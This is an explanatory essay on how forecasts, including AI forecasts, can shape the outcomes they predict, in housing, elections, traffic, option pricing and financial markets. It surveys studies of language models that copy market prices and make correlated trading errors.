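Zillow, the largest American property website, publishes an automatic valuation called the Zestimate for about 104 million homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation*, collected the Zestimates of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Sellers and Zillow can both see that a house is attractive, so simply comparing Zestimates with sellers' prices would prove little. But when Zillow changed its algorithm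 in April, June and October 2019, valuations jumped overnight though the homes had not changed. Fu and colleagues used the part of each jump that came from changes in how the algorithm treated features such as size and age.

When a home's Zestimate was 1% higher, its owner asked for 0.73% more. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. If Zillow overvalues a $400,000 house by 5%, the owner asks for about $14,700 more, and the direct effect adds about $1,600 to the sale price. The 0.08% estimate is less certain because it comes from 1,059 sales in two cities and weakens when the June update is left out.

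House-price estimates are therefore partly self-fulfilling. Counting only the direct effect, b is about 0.08. A higher asking price may also raise the sale price, and if the whole link between the two were causal, b would be about 0.75. That is certainly too high, because better houses both list and sell for more.

Both values are below 1, so errors should fade. In a simulation with 10,000 similar homes, Fu and colleagues raised all the Zestimates at once, by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices rose, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Real prices followed a similar pattern after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Prices in some postcodes rose or fell by more than local conditions explained, but these differences disappeared within months.

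The simulated error happened only once, however. If an algorithm adds the same error to every new estimate, retraining doesn't remove it. Under the linear formula, a constant 1% overestimate would raise sale prices by about 0.09% if b is 0.08, and by 3% if b is 0.75. Zillow averages over many comparable homes, but this cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low.

Sellers can also lose from an overestimate. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* found that owners of overvalued homes asked too much, then cut their price by 2% and took three days longer to sell on average. They were also more likely to withdraw the home from sale, although those who sold got more than owners of similar undervalued homes. On balance, the estimates seem useful. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* summarises a study of 4,027 Pittsburgh listings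 in which Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' gains by 5.94%, mainly by reducing uncertainty about home values.

### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast can affect the result by persuading people that their vote doesn't matter. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this with two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (2020).

In the first study, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%. The second group was also more certain about who would win, and nearly one in ten of them gave the chance of winning as the candidate's share of the vote.

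The second experiment was a game in which 1,171 people played for money, joining a team in each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a randomly chosen forecast. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, for example 70%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

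A forecast that lowers turnout changes the vote shares only if it keeps a larger share of one side's supporters at home. If 5% of supporters on each side stay home, a 52–48 race remains 52–48. The forecast is self-defeating if the leading side loses the larger share, and self-fulfilling if the trailing side does. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no difference between the sides. They suspect that the leading side lost more in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning and mostly reached left-leaning audiences. This is a conjecture about who stayed home, but Clinton lost Wisconsin by only 0.8 points, so under 2% more votes from her own side would have won it.

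The effect on real turnout is probably smaller than in the game, where nobody voted out of civic duty and players saw a forecast seconds before choosing. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote. The largest effect Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout fell by 12 percentage points when people voted after the release of mainland exit polls. Those voters had much stronger information than a forecast, because they practically knew the result. Forecasts probably lower turnout by up to a few points in a race that looks decided. Their effect on the margin is probably much smaller, and its direction is unknown.

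### Navigation apps

Traffic is the clearest case of a self-defeating forecast, because drivers sent to the fastest road slow it down. Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between a main road, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, and a side road that always takes 30. If an app sends everyone down the main road, the trip takes 40 minutes. If the app then responds to the jam by sending everyone down the side road, the main road empties and the app recommends it again.

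Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found swings of this kind in a mathematical model where drivers keep switching between highways to save time. They propose slowing drivers' response to congestion, which amounts to moving b closer to zero. The Berkeley engineer Alexandre Bayen told Route Fifty (2018) that whether apps made whole road networks worse was "an open problem".

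A large simulation later produced mixed results. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, used GPS records to recreate the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, while the other drivers chose roughly the fastest route they knew.

When every driver used a navigation app, cars used up to 14% fewer road segments than with no apps. The apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the results varied by city and app. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everybody used them. In Rome, the benefit from Google Maps peaked at 40% adoption, and at higher levels emissions rose to as much as 2.2% above the no-app level. The benefit from Bing Maps peaked at 20%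 adoption, and emissions eventually rose to 9.1% above the no-app level. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern.

Mixing competing apps gave similar results to using only one, and the routes they recommended overlapped by 76% on average. However, Cornacchia and colleagues probably overstate the crowding, because they used routes based on typical traffic, whereas a real app can redirect drivers once a jam forms.

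Live rerouting shortens trips only up to a point. In the two-road example, drivers who know the current times will settle at 1,000 cars on each road, where both trips take 30 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. With 500 cars on the main road, the average trip would be shorter, because those drivers would take 25 minutes while everyone else still took 30. But to achieve this, the app would have to send some drivers down a road that is five minutes slower for them.

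Google has tested a gentler version on real roads, in a six-month experiment in ten American cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). On alternating days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city if another route took a similar time. This changed under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the extra cars. Google has an interest in this result, but switching the treatment on and off for whole cities is a sound design. Though small, the gains show that a provider with many users can allow for the effect of its own advice, which would be harder for separate providers.

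### Did a formula create its own option prices?

The best-known claim that a model reshaped a financial market concerns options. An option to buy gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, helped develop the theory. Traders can look up every input to the formula except how much the share price will vary. For a share at $100 whose price varies by 30% a year, a three-month option to buy at $100 should cost about $6, ignoring interest.

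The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year, and Black sold traders sheets of calculated prices. If the option traded at $7.50, a trader with a sheet could sell it, buy about half a share as protection, and adjust that holding as the share price moved. If the 30% figure was right, the trader would keep about $1.50. Each sale like this pushed the option's price towards $6.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), argued that the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options fitted poorly at first and came to fit well during the 1970s partly because traders used it. The market also became more like the one the formula assumes, as trading costs fell and borrowing shares became easier. After the crash of October 1987 the fit worsened again. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie suggested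 that using the theory may have made it less accurate, because many investors had followed a selling strategy derived from it, and their sales may have deepened the crash.

One objection is that the formula may simply have been a good forecast, which the market absorbed in the 1970s as it would any other. The formula calculates what it costs to reproduce an option by trading the share, so option prices should approach that cost as trading gets cheaper, whether or not anyone believes the theory. Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb also object that traders priced options with rules of thumb before 1973 and kept using them afterwards.

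The years after 1987 partly support the sceptics, since option prices moved away from the formula even though it remained famous and widely taught. An option's value at expiry also depends on the share price, so a trader who assumes 20% variation when the true figure is 30% will sell a $6 option for $4 and lose $2 on average. A popular but wrong formula therefore loses money for its users, much as a wrong racing model does. MacKenzie's evidence best supports the limited claim that the formula sped up the move to prices that cheap trading would probably have produced anyway.

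### AI forecasters that read the market price

Forecasts and prices can also reinforce each other without changing the event they predict. At about 8:15 on the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The price on the betting exchange PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues see this as evidence that such forecasts influence markets, though traders may have independently misread the same early counts.

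An AI forecaster that looks up market prices can keep them from changing. Suppose a Kalshi contract costs 40 cents and the evidence apart from the price points to 55%. If an AI system gives the price 90% of the weight, its forecast is 41.5%. A trader who consults it sees a gap of 1.5 cents, less than Kalshi's fee of about 1.7 cents, and doesn't trade. The price stays at 40 cents, and the AI forecast seems to confirm it. Other AI systems that read the same price will give similar answers, which look like independent confirmations.

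If trading were free, the price would move to 41.5 cents, the next forecast would be slightly higher, and half the gap would close in about seven rounds. This is the linear example with b equal to the weight on the price. At a weight of 100%, b is 1 and a is zero, so every price is a stable point and the forecast always matches the market price. The event's outcome still reveals the mistake eventually, and a trader with independent evidence can earn about 15 cents per contract before fees.

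AI systems vary widely in how much weight they give to market prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger examined GPT-4.5, then the best language model on their benchmark, ForecastBench. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and 26 of the 122 copied the price exactly. Those prices were about ten days old, so GPT-4.5 would have done better to look up the current ones.

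A weak forecaster can look strong by copying the market price. According to Dominus, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Many outside entries also stayed close to the market price, but that alone doesn't prove they copied it, since good forecasts of the same event should be close to each other.

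Withholding the market price gives a cleaner test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) ran one system with and without news searches, and with and without the price, while blocking the main prediction market websites. These are the Brier scores on ForecastBench's market questions, where lower is better.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and market price | 0.103 |
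| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model and news search | 0.085 |
| Language model, news search and market price | 0.075 |

Without news, the language model made the price less accurate. With a good search, it beat the price without having seen it, so it must have found information that the price lacked. But many of ForecastBench's prices come from sites without real-money trading and are easier to beat.

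On a second set of questions, chosen from actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111 (lower is better). The best blend gave the AI forecast a weight of one third (uncertainty range 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, so adding the AI forecast helped even though it was less accurate than the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that a blend predicted better, in markets where people bet on which words executives would use in calls with investors. These results suggest that AI forecasts can improve prices when the system does its own research and someone combines its forecast with the price.

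The developers' own tests may discourage that independence. *AIA Forecaster* measured accuracy on 1,750 open questions as closeness to the market price, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. This is a reasonable stopgap for comparing two versions of a system, but developers who selected or trained models this way would favour those that repeat the price, and such forecasts would add no information to the market.

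Professional investors may face the same problem with central bank decisions. In the *Financial Times* test of an AI forecaster against the market, the AI started from prices on Polymarket and a futures-based tracker a week before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters stayed at 100% for an interest-rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. The Fed cut rates. One meeting is weak evidence, and Good Judgment sells those forecasts, but an AI that starts from the market price will tend to repeat any errors in it.

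A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that when many automated systems read the same prediction market price and act on it at almost the same time, their reactions become faster and more alike. Markets on what executives will say are a simple case of an outcome responding to a price. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet on.

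Each new language model also trains partly on text that earlier models wrote, which may include their forecasts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that such retraining converges if the share of machine-written text is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites other research in which the models lose variety, a problem known as model collapse. This could lead a forecaster to give too little weight to unlikely events.

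Share prices are more exposed to these loops than contracts on events, because no final result settles them. If everyone wants a 5% return over the next year and expects a $3 dividend, today's price is (forecast of next year's price + 3)/1.05. A forecast of $60 then gives a price of $60. But if everyone's AI forecasts $70, the price becomes $69.52, and the forecast looks nearly right. Here b is about 0.95, so an error takes about 14 rounds of retraining to halve. By comparison, b is 0.08 for the direct effect of a Zestimate on a house sale.

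This assumes that every buyer uses the forecast and nobody trades against it. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied simulated markets where AI agents trade with each other. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next period. The rise confirmed the forecasts of agents that expected recent gains to continue, and this led to more buying, which could sustain a bubble.

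## Whether shared AI forecasts make investors act alike

A shared forecast can push up a share price, and so appear to come true, only if many investors act on it in the same way at about the same time. Investors who use the same AI system won't necessarily do that.

### Same model, same forecast, same trade

Investors who use the same chatbot may get different forecasts, and even those with the same forecast can make different trades. If two investors expect a share to fall, one may sell it while the other keeps it to avoid a tax bill.

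People can also make the same trade without sharing a model. Hong Kong's computer racing teams build their models separately but often back the same horse in the last minute. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, describe two funds that use different kinds of software but read the same prices and company filings and pursue similar goals. If both buy after good news and sell after losses, the market receives the same orders from both.

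Surveys of how many funds use ChatGPT don't measure whether those funds make the same trades. Trading records show whether investors buy and sell together, but they rarely identify which investors used AI.

### What a crowd of similar forecasters is worth

Averaging does not remove the errors that forecasts have in common. Suppose N forecasters are equally good, the variance of each one's errors is σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For n forecasters with independent errors, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

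n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each forecaster is typically off by ten percentage points, the average of 100 independent forecasters is off by one point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about seven points, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly help. These figures assume equal skill, and weak forecasters can make the average even less accurate, as happened when Metaculus pooled 274 bots.

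A market price has the same weakness. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives an example in which AI models and other traders set a price together. When three equally common models make independent errors, the price has an average squared error of 0.25. If every user switches to a single model with half the error variance, each gets a better forecast, but the price's average squared error rises to 0.34. In this example, the single model's error variance would have to fall to a third of the original models' variance for the price to be as accurate as it was with three models.

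### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Researchers call reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture. One danger is that everyone fails together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a model of hiring to prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions and even when it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

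Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A human recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm does slightly better, at 55%, 26% and 19%. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

| What the firms use | Firm A hires the excellent applicant | Firm B does | One of them does |
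|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 41.3% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 44.5% | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.5% | 40.5% | 81.0% |

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two firms hiring from the same applicants, each firm does better with a shared ranking algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both then do worse than if neither had it. Without the algorithm, the firm that chooses second judges the remaining applicants afresh and may spot one its rival overlooked. An applicant whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks last gets no such second chance. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

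The loss in this example is only 1.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Investors who search for neglected companies face a similar problem, because a company that everyone's model overlooks stays cheap. But an investor who notices it can profit by buying its shares, which is a reason to use a different method.

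### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models usually agree because both are right. Researchers therefore look at the questions both models got wrong and count how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, 71 models answered questions with four options, and wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. In the other, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, and wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

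More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. In the four-option set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were about 13 percentage points more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Having the same maker added only two points. In the larger set, a shared maker or basic design mattered slightly more than accuracy, so using different suppliers helps somewhat.

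Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had independent preferences, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

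A test that used trading decisions instead of exam questions gave similar results. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, showed seven models 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the rest. These remaining parts were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no reliable difference. Averaging any number of these models would remove only about half the variance of a single one, so by the formula above they are equivalent to about two independent traders.

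The link with capability is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs of models come from only seven models and so are not independent. Some of the correlation may also be sensible, since two good traders might react in the same way to the recent price trends and analysts' views included in the scenarios.

Live stock picks show much closer agreement. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large American companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same share in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

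This correlation mostly reflects a shared tendency to recommend buying. If three advisers always say "buy", all three are right when the share rises and wrong when it falls, however differently they reasoned. The test also leaves out days when one of the models made no call. Sell recommendations made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls, so most of its disagreement with the others must have come from those calls. But an investor who asked all three whether to buy would still have learned little more than from asking one.

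### Biases that models share

Optimism is one of several errors that different models share. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for 1,283 groups of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank the shares in each group for the following week. Its rankings gave the most weight to the latest returns. Share returns tend to reverse over such short periods, so the shares it preferred tended to do worse.

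In another test, GPT-4o forecast the next month's return from ten years of monthly returns. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while past returns averaged 1.38% and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. It also gave ranges meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time, but only 69% of them did.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the model's bias toward projecting recent returns forward. The most successful, having the model think about research on this bias and rewrite its own instructions, removed only about 30% of it. Other companies' models had the same bias. GPT-4o's forecasts for the whole American market had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. An investor who checks one model's optimistic forecast against another's may therefore mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

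### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists say people are herding when they ignore their own information to copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

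In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time. Each receives a private signal of good or bad news that is right 70% of the time. They can also see earlier trades, and the price changes after each one. In the basic version, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by always following their own signals. In another version, the price adjusts more slowly because there may have been no news, and copying others is sometimes profitable.

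In the basic version, the models followed their own signals 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they ignored their signals in the basic version, they always traded against the crowd.

The models avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In one round, a series of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. A model with a blue (bad) signal calculated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 on average, and bought. But a price of 15.52 already implied two more bad signals than good ones. With another bad signal, the asset was worth only about 7, so the model should have sold. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models copied in 47% of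 decisions in the version where the price adjusts slowly. An investment firm would probably give its models similar guidance, so they might not act as independently as the models in the original test.

The models also made errors when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. A quarter of all decisions were wrong, including every one made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If thousands of investors had relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that market, they would all have traded in the wrong direction without copying one another.

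### When AI traders read the same news

Hansen and Lee's traders had separate private signals, but real investors often start with the same announcement. Li and Bandyopadhyay tested how an announcement's wording affects simulated markets of AI traders. Each market had 15 traders, five from each of three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). The traders differed in cash, holdings and goals, such as earning steady income or protecting their savings.

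Li and Bandyopadhyay ran an experiment with 30 matched pairs of markets, in which traders learned that a company had cut a fifth of its staff. Traders in some markets read only the facts, while those in others also read an explanation of the consequences and of how some traders were reacting.

| Model | Traded, facts only | Traded, with explanation | Share of orders, facts only | Share of orders, with explanation |
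|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 74.7% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18.0% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% |

Mistral's traders only bought, and Qwen's mostly sold. The mix of models stayed the same, but the explanation brought in many more of Mistral's traders, so the market went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

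A change in who trades can leave the balance of orders almost unchanged. In another experiment, in which a company issued new shares, the fuller wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points. But Qwen's extra selling offset extra buying by Mistral and less selling by Llama, so the balance barely changed.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then fixed their main analysis in advance and ran a larger test on six new events. They gave every market the same facts, and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment in half of them. On average, the comments shifted 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% in a repeat test with different wording. The same models gained in both tests for only three of the six events, so it would be hard to predict which model will dominate after a given announcement. Net buying fell in every event, and in the first test it fell from about six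 shares per market to roughly none.

Mixing models did have a clear benefit, which was to make one-sided trading less common. When all 15 traders used Mistral, they submitted only buy orders after new shares were announced, and when all used Qwen, they submitted only sell orders. Only 4 of the 30 mixed markets were completely one-sided.

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agreement among AI traders helped or hurt depending on what they read. A share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline, and the market was less stable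 than with random traders alone.

With neutral comments, every order moved the price in the right direction, but with misleading comments only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did. But the misleading comments included an instruction to use the lower value, and the traders could not independently check that value. A person with no other information might also have followed the instruction.

Newer models don't all believe the same false reports. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) showed three current models hoaxes while they held a share. All three sold their whole holding every time they saw a fake press release. A fake tweet based on the 2013 hack of the Associated Press's account led DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to sell at least 96% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held on, usually because the report needed confirmation. When the tweet kept a name from the original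 hoax, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and usually mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. It apparently recognised the old hoax instead of judging whether the report was plausible.

### What the simulations can and can't settle

The experiments are consistent because traders can make the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee's models had different signals and rarely copied each other. Ross and colleagues' models received the same signal and traded alike, with good results when it was accurate and bad ones when it was misleading. Li and Bandyopadhyay's three kinds of model reacted differently to one announcement, but which of them traded depended on its wording.

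Results also depend heavily on which models researchers choose. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices in AI markets usually stayed near an asset's true value, with fewer booms and crashes than in human markets. But the AI traders also ended up with more similar amounts of money. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested many models in a standard six-trader market experiment and found a wide range of behaviour. It suggests that earlier experiments may have been calm because they tested too few kinds of model. In *Ex Machina*, AI investors decided when to withdraw money from a fund. Simple learning algorithms coordinated and tended to withdraw too early, while language models coordinated less because their beliefs differed.

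None of these markets includes a skilled human trader with separate information and enough money to correct the models' shared mistakes. On the other hand, the simulated traders have no lenders who might force them to sell after a loss. Li and Bandyopadhyay had no true value to compare prices with, so they measured who traded and in which direction, but not whether prices became less accurate. Their models are small and old by current standards.

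### What chatbots tell ordinary investors

MIT Sloan (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked AI for financial advice. Far fewer use it to choose shares. Slashdot's *Experts Urge Caution About Using ChatGPT To Pick Stocks* describes a survey by the trading platform eToro in which 13% of 11,000 individual investors did so.

Chatbots appear to recommend similar kinds of share. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily recommendations from several systems. All the systems suggested holding shares in only a few companies, mainly large ones whose share prices had recently risen. Media attention was the main influence on which companies they recommended. The portfolios did not reliably earn more than their risks would explain.

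According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, early tests found that the wording and tone of the request made no difference. The study included ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models seem to favor recent winners, as GPT-4o did. Media attention is also the same for everyone, so it is a likely reason that people who have never spoken to each other end up with the same shares.

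It is harder to show that people then trade on the advice together. A study by He of 21 ChatGPT outages found that American share prices moved together less while the service was down. The strongest common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market in normal periods and 11.4% during outages. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, and volatility specific to individual companies fell by 12.1%. These results are consistent with ChatGPT making ordinary investors' mistakes more alike, so that fewer of them cancel out.

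But if ChatGPT pushed these investors to the same side of the market, the gap between their buying and selling should have narrowed during outages. He found no reliable change. The study also has no records of individual accounts, so it can't show that the people who used ChatGPT were the ones trading alike.

*When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, from the University at Buffalo School of Management, describes a study that compared trading before and after ChatGPT's release. The study did find that ordinary investors' orders became more one-sided. Trading costs and the advantage of better-informed investors fell at the same time, mainly for companies with detailed, complex filings. Investors may therefore have become more alike because more of them understood the same document correctly. This comparison covers a longer period than He's outages, and other changes in the market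 could have affected the results.

How people use chatbots also affects how similar the answers they get are. A study of 1.7 million stock questions on a Chinese AI platform found that 40% of users asked only one question, according to CUHK Business School. HEC Paris reports that many users start with broad questions, such as which shares are worth watching, and ask more specific ones over time. Someone who asks one broad question gives the chatbot almost no information of their own, so the answer they get is the most likely to match everyone else's.

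### August 2007

Investors can crowd into the same trades without language models. In August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, while the overall stock market moved much less. The funds had built their systems separately but had drawn on much of the same research and price data, so they held many of the same shares. The usual explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares the others also owned, and their losses led them to sell too. Prices recovered much of the fall once the selling stopped, which suggests that the funds' forecasts had not suddenly become wrong.

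Benhamou and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how quickly common strategies can unwind. They also explain why funds take on too much of a shared trade. Like the ten racing bettors with the same forecast, each fund considers only how its trading affects its own returns. In their example with ten funds, each takes a position about 43% larger than would be best for the group.

Forced sales make the problem worse. If every 1% fall in price forces sales that lower it by another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 2%. If those sales lower the price by 1% or more, the fall continues until somebody else decides to buy.

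The danger from shared AI forecasts therefore depends partly on who uses them. A household that buys a popular share on a chatbot's advice usually owns it outright and can wait for the price to recover. A hedge fund may have borrowed heavily to buy the same share, and its lender may demand the money back after a loss. Sheng and colleagues estimate that most hedge funds already used generative AI in 2024.

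A fund can limit the risk by holding less of whatever has recently been moving together. When Benhamou and colleagues applied such a rule to a simple strategy over 760 weeks, the strategy's largest fall in value shrank from 23.6% to 14.1%, though the difference could be due to luck.

### Why trades may stay different

Investors have different goals, so an AI system that knows those goals should give them different advice. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose a cautious, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each of 1,000 invented investors. All three models based their choices mainly on how much risk each one could accept and how long they planned to invest.

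People also describe themselves differently. In a study reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, women more often used words such as "family" and "loan", while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto". The advice women received would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer by retirement. Even when the prompts were identical, the models recommended fewer shares to women. So differences in advice are not always good for the people who receive it.

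This finding and the finding that wording made no difference to chatbots' share recommendations can both be true, because the two studies asked for different things. Personal details changed how much of their money chatbots advised people to put into shares, while requests for shares that would beat the market produced similar lists however people phrased them. Chatbot users may differ in how much risk they take but still buy the same companies.

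Telling a model to play a different role may not be enough to make it trade differently. Hansen and Lee gave their models several roles, including a robo-adviser, a professional trader and an ordinary person driven by greed and fear. All of them traded very similarly, and their explanations showed that they had ignored the role. Goals had more effect in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets. When a company issued new shares, none of the Mistral traders whose goal was to protect their savings made a trade, while 26 of the 41 looking for opportunities did. But every Mistral trader who traded bought, so the goal affected whether they traded but not whether they bought or sold.

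Competition also gives professionals a reason to trade differently from one another, because a signal earns less when rivals use it too. This applies less to households that want a reasonable portfolio and aren't trying to beat other investors.

### What regulators worry about

In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, raised the concern that widespread AI use could make financial firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. Hansen and Lee cite this report and similar warnings by the European Union's securities regulator in 2023, by the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in 2024, and by the Bank of England in 2025.

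These warnings describe a possible risk, and regulators have little data on its size. The board, quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024), wrote that the risks are hard to monitor because consistent data on AI use is scarce. It knows even less about lightly regulated firms, which include many of the hedge funds most likely to borrow and to trade quickly.

Hansen and Lee are more hopeful. They suggest AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles, because the models they tested copied the crowd less than people did. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper gives their own views.

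A column republished in Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) argues that AI could make crises faster and more vicious. It recommends that authorities build AI systems that can communicate directly with those of private firms, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Automatic lending would help in a crisis like that of August 2007, when funds sold because they needed cash, but it would not correct a shared forecast that was wrong.

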